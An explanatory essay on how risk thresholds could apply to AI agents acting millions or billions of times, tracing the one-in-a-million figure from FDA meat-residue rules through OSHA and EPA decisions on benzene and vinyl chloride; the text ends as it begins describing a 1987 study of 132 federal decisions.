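# Acceptable risk thresholds for AI agents that act at machine scale

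## What does a risk threshold limit, and why does the number of actions matter?

A risk threshold is a numerical limit on the probability or frequency of a stated harm. Regulators have used such limits for decades to govern chemicals, industrial plants, aircraft and rockets. The best known, one in a million, began in US food regulation as a limit on a person's lifetime chance of developing cancer. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little human approval of each step. They can act millions or billions of times, which raises the question of what form a risk threshold for them should take.

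Suppose that an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm each time it acts. That chance is negligible for a single action, but over a billion actions it comes to about a thousand serious harms. A billion actions is now a realistic number. The business software company Salesforce said its AI agents and features completed 7.2 billion tasks in a single quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). Most of those tasks could hardly hurt anyone, so it would be wrong to apply the one-in-a-million chance to all of them and conclude that they seriously hurt 7,200 people. Interpreting such totals requires care about what counts as a harm, what counts as an action, and who bears the risk.

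### What goes into a risk figure

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so an organisation may accept a higher failure rate where the potential harm is minor, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. An organisation could tolerate an agent that books the wrong meeting room one time in a hundred, but not one that deletes a live customer database that often. A threshold therefore has to name the harm it limits, such as death, injury or a financial loss above some amount.

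A risk threshold also has to name a *unit of exposure*, such as an action, a task, a flight hour, a launch, a year, or a lifetime. "One in a million" is incomplete without one. If an agent acts for someone 10,000 times a year, a risk of one in a million per action adds up to about one in a hundred per year, which is 10,000 times the risk that person would face at one in a million per year.

Then there is the matter of whose risk the figure describes. Take an imaginary agent that renews prescriptions, with a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming the patient at each renewal. Three different measures apply to it:

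- *Individual risk* is the probability that one given person comes to harm over a stated period. A patient with 20 renewals a year runs an individual risk of 20 in a million, or 1 in 50,000, per year.
- *Population risk* is the expected number of people harmed across everyone exposed over a stated period. If five million such patients use the agent, it handles 100 million renewals and should harm about 100 people a year.
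- *Societal risk* is the frequency of single events that harm many people at once. If a faulty update gave 1,000 patients the wrong dose on the same night, and this happened once in ten years, the societal risk would be a one-in-ten chance each year of a thousand-person accident.

The last two cases have the same average, 100 people a year, yet few health ministries would treat them alike. Growth in the service also increases the expected number of victims without increasing individual risk. If another five million patients sign up, each existing patient's risk stays at 1 in 50,000 while the expected number of victims doubles. A limit on individual risk alone would permit this however large the service became.

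### Agents, deployments and fleets

Most current agents consist of a large language model (an AI system that takes in and produces text) running in a loop. As Reid and colleagues describe it, the model plans a step, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. A tool is a function such as sending an email or editing a file. The surrounding software turns the model's output into actions and may pause at set points for a person's approval. One design can run as many copies, or instances, at once, each with its own task and its own record of what has happened so far.

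A *deployment* is one operator's use of an agent system for a stated purpose, with stated permissions and users. A bank's customer-service agent is one deployment whether the bank runs a single copy or ten thousand. A *fleet* is all the running copies of agents that share a model, whether they belong to one deployment or several.

Fleets can be much larger than any deployment in them, because so few companies make the underlying models. The 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agent products, found that most rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and that only the leading AI laboratories and Chinese developers run their own models. A bank, a retailer and a hospital that have no dealings with one another may therefore belong to the same fleet. Each can count its own agent's actions but not the fleet's. The model's developer may not be able to count the fleet's actions either.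 In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out that a developer that has published a model for others to run has trouble observing what goes wrong.

### From one action to many

Let *p* be the probability that one action causes the harm in question, and *N* the number of actions. The expected number of harms is

expected harms = N × p

The chance of at least one harm takes another step. Each action passes without harm with probability 1 − p. If the actions are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely, then all N pass without harm with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. Whatever remains is the chance that something goes wrong at least once:

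chance of at least one harm = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For a probability of one in a million per action (p = 10^-6), the two formulas give:

| Actions (N) | Expected harms | Chance of at least one harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | about 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | about 63% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | practically 100% |

The middle row tends to mislead people. A million actions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, do not make harm certain. A little over a third of such runs end with no harm, and about a quarter end with two or more harms. In the bottom row, luck has almost no effect on the outcome. The chance that a billion actions cause no harm is less than one in 10^434, and 95% of the time the number of harms would fall between roughly 940 and 1,060.

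When p is small, the second formula is very nearly 1 − e^(−Np), so the result depends almost entirely on the product of N and p. An operator who wanted no more than a 1% chance of any serious harm in a billion actions would need a p of about one in a hundred billion, which is 100,000 times stricter than one in a million.

Only the second formula assumes that failures are independent. The average number of failures is N × p even when they are related (if p varies from action to action, the average is the sum of the separate values). If copies of the same model fail together, the second formula no longer holds, and the same average number of failures is concentrated in rarer, larger accidents.

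One fair objection to this count is that it ignores the harms people would have caused doing the same work. If people used to do the same billion tasks and caused serious harm five times in a million, they caused 5,000 harms, and the agents have prevented 4,000 of them. A cap on total harm that ignored this could keep the more dangerous method in use. But the objection applies only to tasks that someone would otherwise have done. Agents are cheap and fast enough that operators also give them work nobody would have paid a person to do, and the harms from that work are additional. Faisal (2026), in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*, gives the task count as 4 billion for the previous quarter and 7.2 billion for the latest. It seems unlikely that human staff were doing most of those extra 3.2 billion tasks three months earlier.

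### Acceptable, tolerable and de minimis risk

Regulators distinguish between acceptable, tolerable and de minimis risks because they have to decide what to demand of whoever creates the risk. An *acceptable* risk is one that the regulator permits without requiring the operator to reduce it further. A *tolerable* risk is one that the regulator permits only while the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. A *de minimis* risk is too small for the regulator to act on. As an illustration, a regulator of the prescription agent might disregard any yearly individual risk below one in ten million, accept risks from there up to one in a million, and tolerate risks up to one in ten thousand if the operator kept working to reduce them. The agent's risk of 1 in 50,000 a year would then be tolerable.

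Large numbers of actions create the most difficulty for the de minimis category. A rule that disregarded any *action* with less than a two-in-a-million chance of serious harm would exempt all billion actions in the table, along with the thousand harms. Per-action limits still protect a person who meets the agent only now and then, but they don't cap the total harm.

Choosing a risk threshold is a policy decision, whereas an estimate of p comes from counting harms and actions or from a model. A threshold can be unwise or unfair, but it can't be inaccurate in the way an estimate can. Two officials who agree that the prescription agent will harm 100 patients a year can still disagree about whether to license it. A large N also magnifies errors in the estimate. An operator who believes that p is one in a million when it is really three in a million will underestimate the harm from a billion actions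 by 2,000 cases.

N also depends on what is counted as a single action. Salesforce counts "agentic work units", which *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?* defines as discrete tasks, such as processing a prompt, completing a chain of reasoning or invoking a tool. A summary of an email thread and a transfer of money can therefore each count as one unit. Faisal describes the earlier quarter's 4 billion tasks as a "recalibrated" figure, so the number also depends on how the company currently counts. An operator that began counting in smaller tasks would report fewer harms per task without making its customers any safer.

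### How much deployments differ

Any limit on agents has to apply to very different deployments. Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index Second Edition* reports that the company's retail and travel customers averaged more than 100,000 agent actions per account by the end of the period it covers, while its healthcare and manufacturing customers used fewer but more complex agents. The jewellery brand Pandora has an agent that handles 60% of routine support requests at peak times. PenFed, a credit union for military families, has an agent that checks balances and loan statuses and transfers funds. If both agents failed equally often, PenFed's customers could lose much more.

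Agents' permissions vary as widely as the number of actions they take. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted companies that use or supply agents and found two common patterns. One is the internal productivity agent, such as a coding assistant, whose output a person can review or a program can test. The other is the agent that deals with outsiders under tight restrictions, such as one that answers customers' questions from a fixed handbook. Consumer agents such as OpenClaw, by contrast, pursue open-ended requests with a high degree of autonomy. Their users have no risk department to answer to, so they approve the risk themselves and may not consider it first.

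The broadest evidence on what agents can do comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK government's AI Security Institute. Stein collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the main standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein used a language model to sort them into tools that only read information, tools that help an agent reason, and "action" tools that change something outside the agent. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the sixteen months. Much of that rise came from general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer and so could enable many kinds of harm.

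Most action tools in the collection support medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems. Finance is the exception, and the number of servers (small programs that each offer one or more tools) able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. These figures are much more useful for judging severity than N, because a download records an installation, and an installed tool may act a million times or never. Stein also cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents limited how far they could go unsupervised, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. An agent limited this way and one with free use of a browser may run on the same model, which is a reason to doubt any limit based on the model alone. Matias and Zhang similarly argue to regulators in New York that risk criteria should account for autonomy, deployment context and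 tool use.

Size is the quantity that changes fastest. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a McKinsey survey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Meta's agent system Muse, released in September 2026, passed four million users within weeks. OpenAI's Codex, which began as a coding agent, had more than 5 million weekly users in early June, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). By late August it had about 20 million, according to the head of Codex, as reported in *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. In October, 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026) gave a figure of more than 40 million, which includes the companion product ChatGPT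 Work and so overstates the growth of Codex itself.

Even with that allowance, a per-user limit set in June would have allowed up to eight times as much total harm by October. The number of actions has probably grown even faster, since OpenAI also found that its users were increasingly running several tasks at once.

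## Where did one in a million come from?

The one-in-a-million threshold comes from US regulation of meat. The law required that meat contain no residue of cancer-causing drugs, and in the 1970s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide how small a residue could be treated as none. It chose an amount that would add at most one in a million to a person's lifetime chance of cancer. Other agencies later applied the number to pesticides, waste sites and other hazards, often without specifying that it meant a person's added lifetime chance of cancer.

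### A ban with an exception

In 1958 Congress added the Delaney Clause to the federal food law. The clause forbids the FDA from approving any food additive that tests have shown to cause cancer in people or animals (Merrill, *Regulating Carcinogens in Food*, 1978). The FDA must refuse an additive that gives rats tumours at enormous doses, however little of it people would eat. In *Unresolved Issues in the Conflict Between Individual Freedom and Government Control* (1978), Peter Barton Hutt, a former chief lawyer of the FDA, described the ban as part of a policy, then more than 70 years old, of tolerating no risk in the food supply.

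The ban was awkward for cattle farmers, who made their animals grow faster with diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that causes cancer. In 1962 Congress therefore allowed carcinogenic animal drugs as long as the drug did not harm the animals and a government-approved test found no residue of it in the meat.

Whether a test finds a drug residue in meat depends on how sensitive the test is. According to Merrill, chemists in 1958 could detect nothing smaller than 50 parts per million, and twenty years later they could detect parts per trillion. A drug could become illegal just because a laboratory had bought a better instrument. Manufacturers also had a reason to submit crude tests. The FDA eventually conceded that it could not conclude for any such drug that no trace remained.

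In the Federal Register (1973), the official journal of US rules, the FDA proposed to start from risk instead. It would calculate how much residue a person could eat with a risk small enough to disregard, then require a test that could detect that amount. If the test found nothing, the meat would count as free of residue. So the number began as a specification for laboratory tests, and the rule became known as "sensitivity of the method."

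### How to calculate a "virtually safe" dose

The FDA took its calculation from *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (Mantel and Bryan, 1961), a paper by two researchers at the National Cancer Institute. *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) reports that the government had asked the institute for guidance after the cranberry scare of 1959. Inspectors had found traces of a carcinogenic weedkiller in cranberries shortly before Thanksgiving, and the resulting panic nearly ruined the industry.

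Mantel and Bryan began by pointing out that no experiment can show a substance to be absolutely safe. Suppose that 100 mice receive a dose and none develops a tumour. If each mouse had a probability P of developing one, the chance of seeing none is (1 − P)^100, the same calculation as for a run of actions that pass without harm. Mantel and Bryan asked how large P could be before a clean result had only a 1% chance of happening:

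(1 − P)^100 = 0.01, so P = 4.5%

If a laboratory gives a dose to 100 mice and none develops a tumour, the dose could still cause tumours in one mouse in 22. To show directly that the risk was below one in 100 million, the laboratory would need to test about 460 million mice and find no tumours.

Since nobody can run that experiment, Mantel and Bryan extrapolated from the dose they could test to a much lower one. They chose a target risk of one in 100 million, which they called "virtual safety" and described as arbitrary. They also had to assume how quickly risk falls as the dose falls.

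To do this, they placed each risk on a bell curve. A risk of 4.5% lies 1.695 standard deviations below the middle of the curve, and a risk of one in 100 million lies 5.612 below it. They assumed that every tenfold cut in the dose lowers the risk by one standard deviation. The two risks are 3.917 standard deviations apart, so the "safe" dose is the dose the mice received divided by 10^3.917, or about 8,300.

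They believed this assumption was cautious because in most experiments the risk fell faster. With antibiotics, a tenfold change in dose typically moved the response by about three standard deviations, and with some poisons by ten or more. But they acknowledged that no one could check the assumption at doses so far below those tested.

The result also depends on how many animals a company tests:

| Mice tested, none with tumours | Highest risk consistent with the result | "Safe" dose, as a fraction of the tested dose |
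|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 1/190,000 |
| 100 | 4.5% | 1/8,300 |
| 1,000 | 0.45% | 1/1,000 |

Mantel and Bryan saw this as an advantage. A company with little evidence could still get a limit, though a strict one, and could get a higher one by testing more animals.

### Why the FDA moved to one in a million

In its 1973 proposal, the FDA gave one in 100 million as an example of a suitable risk, and it too called the resulting level arbitrary. It gave more thought to exposure. Animals in the experiments received a dose every day for life, whereas people eat foods such as turkey kidneys only occasionally. The FDA proposed adjusting the limit for this difference, based on the people who ate the most of a food rather than the average consumer.

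The FDA made a similar adjustment for how often farmers used a drug. If a disease affects at most 10% of animals, at most 10% of the animals sold will have received the drug for it, so the FDA put a consumer's chance of continuous exposure at no more than 10%. A drug with a risk of one in 10 million under continuous exposure would then meet a limit of one in 100 million. So from the start, the FDA tied its threshold to how often a person was exposed to the hazard.

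The final rule of February 1977 raised the permitted risk from one in 100 million to one in a million. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, a research note that quotes the FDA's notices, gives the agency's reasons. Many commenters had called the earlier figure unnecessarily conservative, and the FDA agreed that it was "unduly limiting" for little gain in public health. When the FDA reopened the rule in 1979, it explained that the level should be as high as possible without significantly increasing the human risk of cancer, so that farmers and food companies could go on using the products Congress had meant to allow. Outsiders had suggested levels from one in 20,000 to one in 100 million. The FDA found it difficult to choose between one in 10,000 and one in a million, and took the more cautious figure.

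In 1977 the FDA showed how small the cancer risk was by comparing it with the average risk of dying in a motor accident, about 1 in 4,000 per year. The cancer risk, however, was for a lifetime. Over 70 years, the risk of dying in a motor accident is about 1 in 57, so the FDA's case was stronger than its comparison suggested.

Sadowitz and Graham (1995) give a different reason for the change in *A Survey of Residual Cancer Risks*. They say the FDA relaxed the number when it replaced Mantel and Bryan's model with a more protective one, in which risk is proportional to dose. The 1977 rule contradicts this because it applies one in a million to the Mantel–Bryan calculation, which means the number changed before the model did.

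The change of model still mattered a great deal. Before about 1960, toxicologists generally assumed that every poison had a threshold dose below which it did no harm. In the 1970s scientists came to think that a mutation in a single cell could lead to cancer, which made a threshold unlikely for substances that cause mutations, as Crump recalls in *Cancer Risk Assessment and the Biostatistical Revolution of the 1970s* (2018). Crump, Hoel and colleagues (1976) had argued mathematically that if a chemical adds to a process already causing cancers, the extra risk at low doses rises in proportion to the dose under almost any model.

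The mouse experiment shows why comparing two risk thresholds also requires comparing the methods used to estimate risk. If risk falls in a straight line with dose, reducing it from 4.5% to one in a million requires cutting the dose by a factor of 45,000. Under Mantel and Bryan's original method, a factor of only 8,300 was enough to reach one in 100 million, and about 1,100 would have been enough to reach one in a million. The FDA's looser target, combined with the straight line, therefore permits less than a fifth of the dose that the stricter target permitted under the older method.

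The FDA issued the lasting version of its rule in December 1987, and eCFR's *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987) shows that it was still in force in August 2026. The limit is the concentration in the test animals' diet that corresponds to a maximum lifetime cancer risk of one in a million for those animals. The FDA then assumes that the same concentration in the human diet does not significantly increase cancer risk.

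### What the officials remembered

By 1991 one in a million was in use across US environmental regulation, and Kathryn Kelly, a toxicologist at a private firm, tried to find out where it came from. She found nothing in the literature, so she telephoned federal and state agencies, the White House, congressional staff, environmental groups and two former heads of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). No official at any agency that used the number knew its basis, and an official at a federal agency told her, "You really shouldn't be asking these questions." One person said it was the chance of being hit by lightning, another had assumed it was chosen because it sounded nice, and a third described a closed-door political decision in the 1970s. Another guess, "pesticides legislation or the Delaney Clause", was half right.

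Kelly eventually traced the number to the FDA's rule, and from there to Mantel and Bryan. Mantel replied, "We just pulled it out of a hat," when asked how they had settled on one in 100 million.

The survey was informal, and Kelly does not report how many people answered. It is good evidence that the agencies had forgotten where the number came from, but weaker evidence that the number was completely arbitrary, as Kelly concludes. Mantel was talking about one in 100 million, and the FDA gave reasons for moving to one in a million, although they would have supported one in 100,000 about as well. Kelly also writes that there was virtually no public debate and that the FDA received only two comments on its proposed rules, but the FDA's 1979 notice refers to many comments on the 1973 figure. The FDA's account is probably more reliable because the agency was describing its own recent files.

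Two participants later wrote memoirs of the period for the journal *Dose-Response*. Joseph Rodricks, then an FDA scientist, recalls in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (2019) that Hutt, then the FDA's chief lawyer, proposed one in a million after long discussions with Rodricks and others. This account agrees with Kelly's about how the FDA got from Mantel's figure to its own, but it describes a deliberate choice by people who knew what they were replacing.

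Rodricks also recalls that Hutt wanted the straight-line model from the start, because the Mantel–Bryan method could not reliably give an upper limit at low doses. This seems to conflict with the 1977 rule. Perhaps the published rule departed from Hutt's proposal, or Rodricks may have merged two steps in a memory more than forty years old. *The origin of the 10⁻⁶ "one in a million" acceptable cancer risk*, a research note with excerpts from both memoirs, quotes Crump as writing that apparently no regulatory agency ever used the Mantel–Bryan method. This is consistent with the FDA's record if Crump means the original version, because the FDA had already modified the method in 1973 by estimating from each experiment how quickly risk fell with dose. The FDA reopened the 1977 rule two years after adopting it.

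Kelly's most useful point is that other regulators changed the purpose of the number. The FDA used one in a million as a de minimis level, treating the risk as "essentially zero" and not looking further below it. Other regulators made it the maximum they would accept, so everything above it looked forbidden. Kelly compares this to a rule that treats a car moving at less than one mile an hour as standing still, which someone then mistakes for a speed limit. The FDA is partly responsible for the confusion, because it wrote of an "acceptable" risk in both 1973 and 1979.

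### From meat to workplaces and waste sites

*If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* recounts that agencies took a 1980 Supreme Court ruling as a strong signal that they needed numerical risk assessments before they regulated. The case concerned a limit on workers' exposure to benzene, an industrial solvent and a component of petrol. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, had based the limit on its 1977 policy of reducing exposure to carcinogens as far as was feasible. The court struck the limit down because OSHA had not first shown that benzene posed a significant risk at the levels in question.

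Justice John Paul Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer clearly would not qualify, while a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. Sadowitz and Graham present both as lifetime risks, but in the opinion the first is the risk from a single drink of chlorinated water, and the second is the risk from regularly breathing petrol vapour that contains benzene. Someone who took eight drinks of chlorinated water a day for 70 years would run a risk of about 1 in 5,000, which is much closer to Stevens's significant risk than to his insignificant one.

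Stevens left risks between the two figures to OSHA's judgement. The agency has generally used one in a thousand as its benchmark for a significant risk. Labour groups complained that officials and industry lawyers had come to think OSHA should do nothing about risks below that level, a confusion much like the one Kelly found.

The EPA took up risk assessment on a large scale in the 1980s. Its best-known use of one in a million is in Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. A 1986 manual called for clean-ups that reduced the lifetime cancer risk to between one in 10,000 and one in 10 million. The revised plan of 1990 changed the range to between one in 10,000 and one in a million. According to Kelly, the EPA made one in a million the "point of departure" for setting each site's target but allowed the final risk to be higher, in some circumstances even above one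 in 10,000. A lawyer who helped to draft the plan said that a single strict level would have ruled out too many remedies before anyone could compare them.

Courts blocked some other uses of the number. When the FDA tried to permit colour additives with a risk below one in a million, a court ruled in 1987 that Congress had intended zero risk. Another court rejected a similar policy for pesticides in processed food. The FDA could use the number for animal drugs because the agency could interpret the phrase "no residue" in the law. In other areas regulators accepted more risk. Kelly cites a review of 132 federal decisions that put the risk accepted in practice at about one in 10,000. The EPA recommended action on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, only at a lifetime risk of about one in 100.

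### What the number meant

As the FDA used it, one in a million was an upper estimate of a person's added lifetime chance of developing cancer from the residue of one substance. Changing any of these terms can change the level of risk by a large factor.

The one-in-a-million risk is added to a much larger one. Kelly puts an American's chance of developing cancer from all causes at about one in three, so a further one in a million raises it by 0.0003%. An agency that sets this limit restricts only the added risk, so a person's total risk can still be high.

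The risk covers a *lifetime*. Spread over 70 years, one in a million is about one in 70 million per year, far below the one in a million per year that British safety regulators use for the risk of death. For the earlier example of an agent that acts for one person 10,000 times a year, the gap is wider still over 70 years, if failures are independent:

| Limit of one in a million | Resulting risk over 70 years |
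|---|---|
| per lifetime | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| per year | about 1 in 14,000 |
| per action | about 1 in 2 |

To keep this person's lifetime risk at one in a million, the agent would need a failure probability of about 1.4 in a trillion per action.

Popular accounts of risk often ignore the time period. Dini's *One in a Million* lists activities that each carry a one-in-a-million chance of death, such as smoking 1.4 cigarettes, travelling six minutes by canoe and driving 300 miles. These are risks per activity, and many people drive 300 miles every week or two. Dini also repeats a claim that the EPA would ban women from the workplace if it could, because a woman's chance of being killed at work by someone she knows is one in 600,000. That figure has no stated time period and is based on killings that have happened, whereas the EPA's number is a cautious estimate of cancers that may never occur.

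The limit applies to each substance separately, so a person exposed to 100 carcinogens, each at its limit, could face a combined risk of up to about one in 10,000. Risks could add up the same way if the limit applied to each AI agent and one person dealt with 100 of them.

Finally, the number is an upper estimate of the risk. *Fundamentals of Risk Assessment* (Whipple, 1986) says the EPA called such figures "plausible upper bounds" and generally assumed that the true risk could be as low as zero. That caution comes from the way analysts extrapolate from animals, so it is lost when the same threshold is applied to a failure rate obtained by counting. An agent with a counted failure rate of one in a million actions actually fails that often on average, whereas a drug residue at the FDA's limit may never give anyone cancer.

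The definition also leaves out how many people bear the risk. Sadowitz and Graham point out that the FDA was protecting some 200 million meat consumers. If all of them had eaten residue at the limit throughout their lives, the upper estimate would have been 200 cancers, or about three a year. Several EPA offices applied the same figure to a single hypothetical person with the greatest possible exposure. If 1,000 people lived near a waste site and each had that person's risk, the expected number of cancers would be 0.001. The individual risk is the same in both cases, but the expected number of cancers differs by a factor of 200,000.

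## How did environmental regulators weigh the most exposed person against the total number of cases?

A court told the EPA to determine what risk from toxic air pollution was acceptable before considering cost. In the late 1980s, the agency therefore had to decide how much the size of the exposed population mattered. It could limit the risk to the most exposed person, limit the total number of cancers, or weigh the two together. It decided to weigh them together but set a number only for the most exposed person.

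### The Vinyl Chloride ruling

The Clean Air Act required the EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants to a level that gave "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". This standard was hard to apply to carcinogens, because scientists knew of no risk-free dose for many of them. The EPA therefore weighed the health risk together with the cost and feasibility of reducing it. In 1984 it used this method to drop proposed standards for three sources of benzene, because it judged the risks too small to justify federal rules.

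The EPA had also withdrawn a proposal to tighten its limits on vinyl chloride, the gas from which manufacturers make PVC plastic. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. In July 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the agency had acted improperly by considering cost and feasibility before it had determined what was safe. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989) describes the two steps that the court set out:

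1. The EPA determines what level of risk is "safe" or "acceptable". It may consider only health, and must ignore cost and feasibility.
2. The EPA sets the standard at that level or below it, so as to provide an ample margin of safety. Here it may consider cost, feasibility and anything else that is relevant.

The court said that "safe" did not mean free of risk, and gave driving a car and breathing city air as examples of activities that few people would call unsafe. It did not set an acceptable level of risk itself, but required the EPA to decide "what risks are acceptable in the world in which we live".

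These examples did not help the agency much. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1988), the proposal that responded to the ruling, puts an average American's lifetime chance of dying in a car accident at about 1 in 100. People accept that risk because cars are useful, but the ruling barred the EPA from considering an activity's benefits in the first step.

The EPA then surveyed the risks that Americans lived with and those that regulators had permitted, and found no level that was acceptable in every case. The FDA had allowed residues of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, in fish at a lifetime cancer risk of 7 in 100,000. That implied 34 cancers a year among people who ate a lot of fish. The EPA had allowed some uses of the pesticide chlorobenzilate at a tenth of that risk or less, which implied two to nine cancers a year.

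### Four definitions of acceptable risk

The 1988 proposal relied mainly on two measures. The *maximum individual risk* is the estimated lifetime cancer risk of someone who spends 70 years, 24 hours a day, where the pollution is worst. The *incidence* is the population risk, counted in cancers a year. To calculate it, the EPA multiplied each level of risk by the number of people at that level, added up the results and divided by 70 years:

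cases per year = (risk × people) / 70, added up over all levels of risk

Ranking hazards by the risk to the most exposed person can give the opposite order from ranking them by total cases. A hazard that gave each of the 230 million Americans of the mid-1980s a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1 million would be expected to cause 230 cases over 70 years, or about three a year. A factory that gave each of 10,000 neighbours a risk of 1 in 10,000 would be expected to cause one case in the same period. The factory's neighbours each face 100 times the risk, but the nationwide hazard causes 230 times as many cases.

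EPA asked for comments on four ways of deciding whether a risk was acceptable:

| Approach | When a risk would be acceptable |
|---|---|
| A | Case by case, considering all the health evidence, with a preference for a maximum individual risk of 1 in 10,000 or less |
| B | The whole category of sources causes no more than one cancer a year |
| C | The maximum individual risk is 1 in 10,000 or less |
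| D | The maximum individual risk is one in a million or less |

Approach B had the advantage of measuring the effect on public health as a whole, and its estimates were also likely to be more accurate. The maximum individual risk depends on predicting the air quality at one spot and assuming that somebody lives there for life. Errors in estimating the total number of cases tend to average out, and the total is the same whether one person lives in a house for 70 years or ten people live there in turn over that time.

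However, Approach B would have permitted individual risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 in four of the categories that the EPA examined, including sources of other pollutants, because few people lived close enough to face them. It could also reject sources that posed only a tiny risk to each person. About 200 million people lived within 50 kilometres of the country's 50,000 coal-fired boilers, which release small amounts of radioactive material. Approach D would have accepted the boilers because each person's risk was below one in a million, but Approach B would have rejected them because together they were expected to cause more than one case a year.

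The result under Approach B also depended on how officials defined a category. The EPA pointed out that a single leaking pipe might cause very little harm while all the plants in an industry together caused a significant amount. If the agency split one category into two, a limit of one case a year for each would permit twice as many cancers.

Approaches C and D were easy to understand and gave everyone the same protection, but they did not account for the number of people at risk. The EPA suggested that a risk of 1 in 100 might be acceptable if one person faced it and unacceptable if 1,000 people did. Approach D would also have forced some or all of the plants in each benzene category to stop operating. Approach A avoided these problems because the EPA would consider all factors, but the public might find the resulting decisions inconsistent or hard to follow.

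The agency also published a graph that combined a limit of 1 in 10,000 on any person's risk with a limit of less than one case a year overall. It presented the graph as an illustration, not as a fifth approach.

EPA received more than 275 comments. It reported the following year that industry largely favoured Approach A, while many private citizens, state agencies and public interest groups favoured Approach D. Approach C had some supporters. Nobody favoured Approach B, which companies generally considered too strict and the other groups too lax.

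### The benzene rule of 1989

The final rule combined parts of all four approaches. In the first step, the EPA would presume that a maximum individual risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 was acceptable. It would then consider the total number of cases, how many people were at each level of risk, how strong the evidence was and how uncertain the estimates were. These factors could lead it to accept a higher risk or reject a lower one. In the second step, it would try to bring as many people as possible below a risk of 1 in a million, taking cost and feasibility into account.

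EPA set a goal of one-in-a-million risk for most of the population and a flexible ceiling of 1 in 10,000 for the person in most danger. It set no limit on the total number of cases. One commenter had suggested replacing the preferred individual risk with a preferred number of cases, but EPA replied that this "would not ensure any particular level of protection for individuals".

The EPA's decision on ethylbenzene and styrene plants shows how the two steps worked. These plants make ethylbenzene from benzene and turn it into styrene. Thirteen were operating in 1985, and state rules had already cut their emissions by at least 98%. The maximum individual risk was 2 in 100,000, well below the ceiling. About 600 people had a risk of around 1 in 100,000, which implied one cancer every 5,000 years. Some 400,000 others, at least 90% of the people living within 20 kilometres, had a risk below one in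 a million. The expected total for the whole country was about one cancer every 330 years, with nearly all cases in this larger group. The EPA judged this level of risk acceptable.

In the second step, the EPA considered requiring controls on the few remaining sources of emissions. These would have halved the maximum individual risk and reduced the total to one cancer case every 1,000 years. They would have cost $200,000 a year, or about $100 million for each cancer prevented. The EPA called the cost small but disproportionate to the benefit, and did not require the new controls. It also did not make the existing controls mandatory, because the plants saved fuel and recovered valuable product by using them.

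The rule covered three other sources of benzene. The last column of the table is calculated from the EPA's estimates of what the next stricter level of control would cost and how many cancers it would prevent, in dollars of 1979 to 1984:

| Source | Maximum individual risk | Cases a year | Cost per further cancer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethylbenzene and styrene plants | 2 in 100,000 | 0.003 | $100 million |
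| Storage tanks | 3 in 100,000, down from as much as 4 in 10,000 | 0.04, down from 0.05–0.1 | $120 million |
| Coke by-product plants | 2 in 10,000, down from 7 in 1,000 | 0.05, down from 2 | $300 million |
| Equipment leaks | 6 in 10,000 | 0.2 | $520 million |

The EPA applied the ceiling very flexibly. Coke by-product plants recover chemicals from the gas given off when coal is made into coke, and their estimated risk was twice the presumptive limit. The EPA accepted this because only about 100 people faced a risk of 1 in 10,000 or more, and because its estimate assumed that the plants would run at full capacity for 70 years. The estimated risk from equipment leaks was six times the limit. The EPA believed that its figures for leaks greatly overstated the real emissions, but it had no better ones. These judgements may have been reasonable, but a regulator that can set aside an estimate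 as too cautious has considerable freedom in applying the limit.

According to the figures for equipment leaks, about a million people had a cancer risk between one in a million and 1 in 10,000, and could expect one case among them every 25 years. Another 200 million had a risk below one in a million, and could expect one case every five years. Most of the expected victims therefore already had the level of protection that the EPA was aiming for, which the agency gave as one of its reasons for not requiring more controls. In effect, it gave a cancer less weight if the victim was one of many people at a very small risk.

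Congress considered making a numerical risk level binding. The main House and Senate bills of 1989 would have used one to determine how strict emission standards had to be (Rosenthal, Gray and Graham, 1992, *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals*). The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 kept such a number only as a trigger for further review.

### What agencies did in practice

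Before the benzene rule, several researchers had tried to work out which risks federal agencies accepted in practice. The largest study, *Cancer risk management* (Travis, Richter and colleagues, 1987), compared the estimated risk before each of 132 federal decisions on carcinogens with what the agency did about it.

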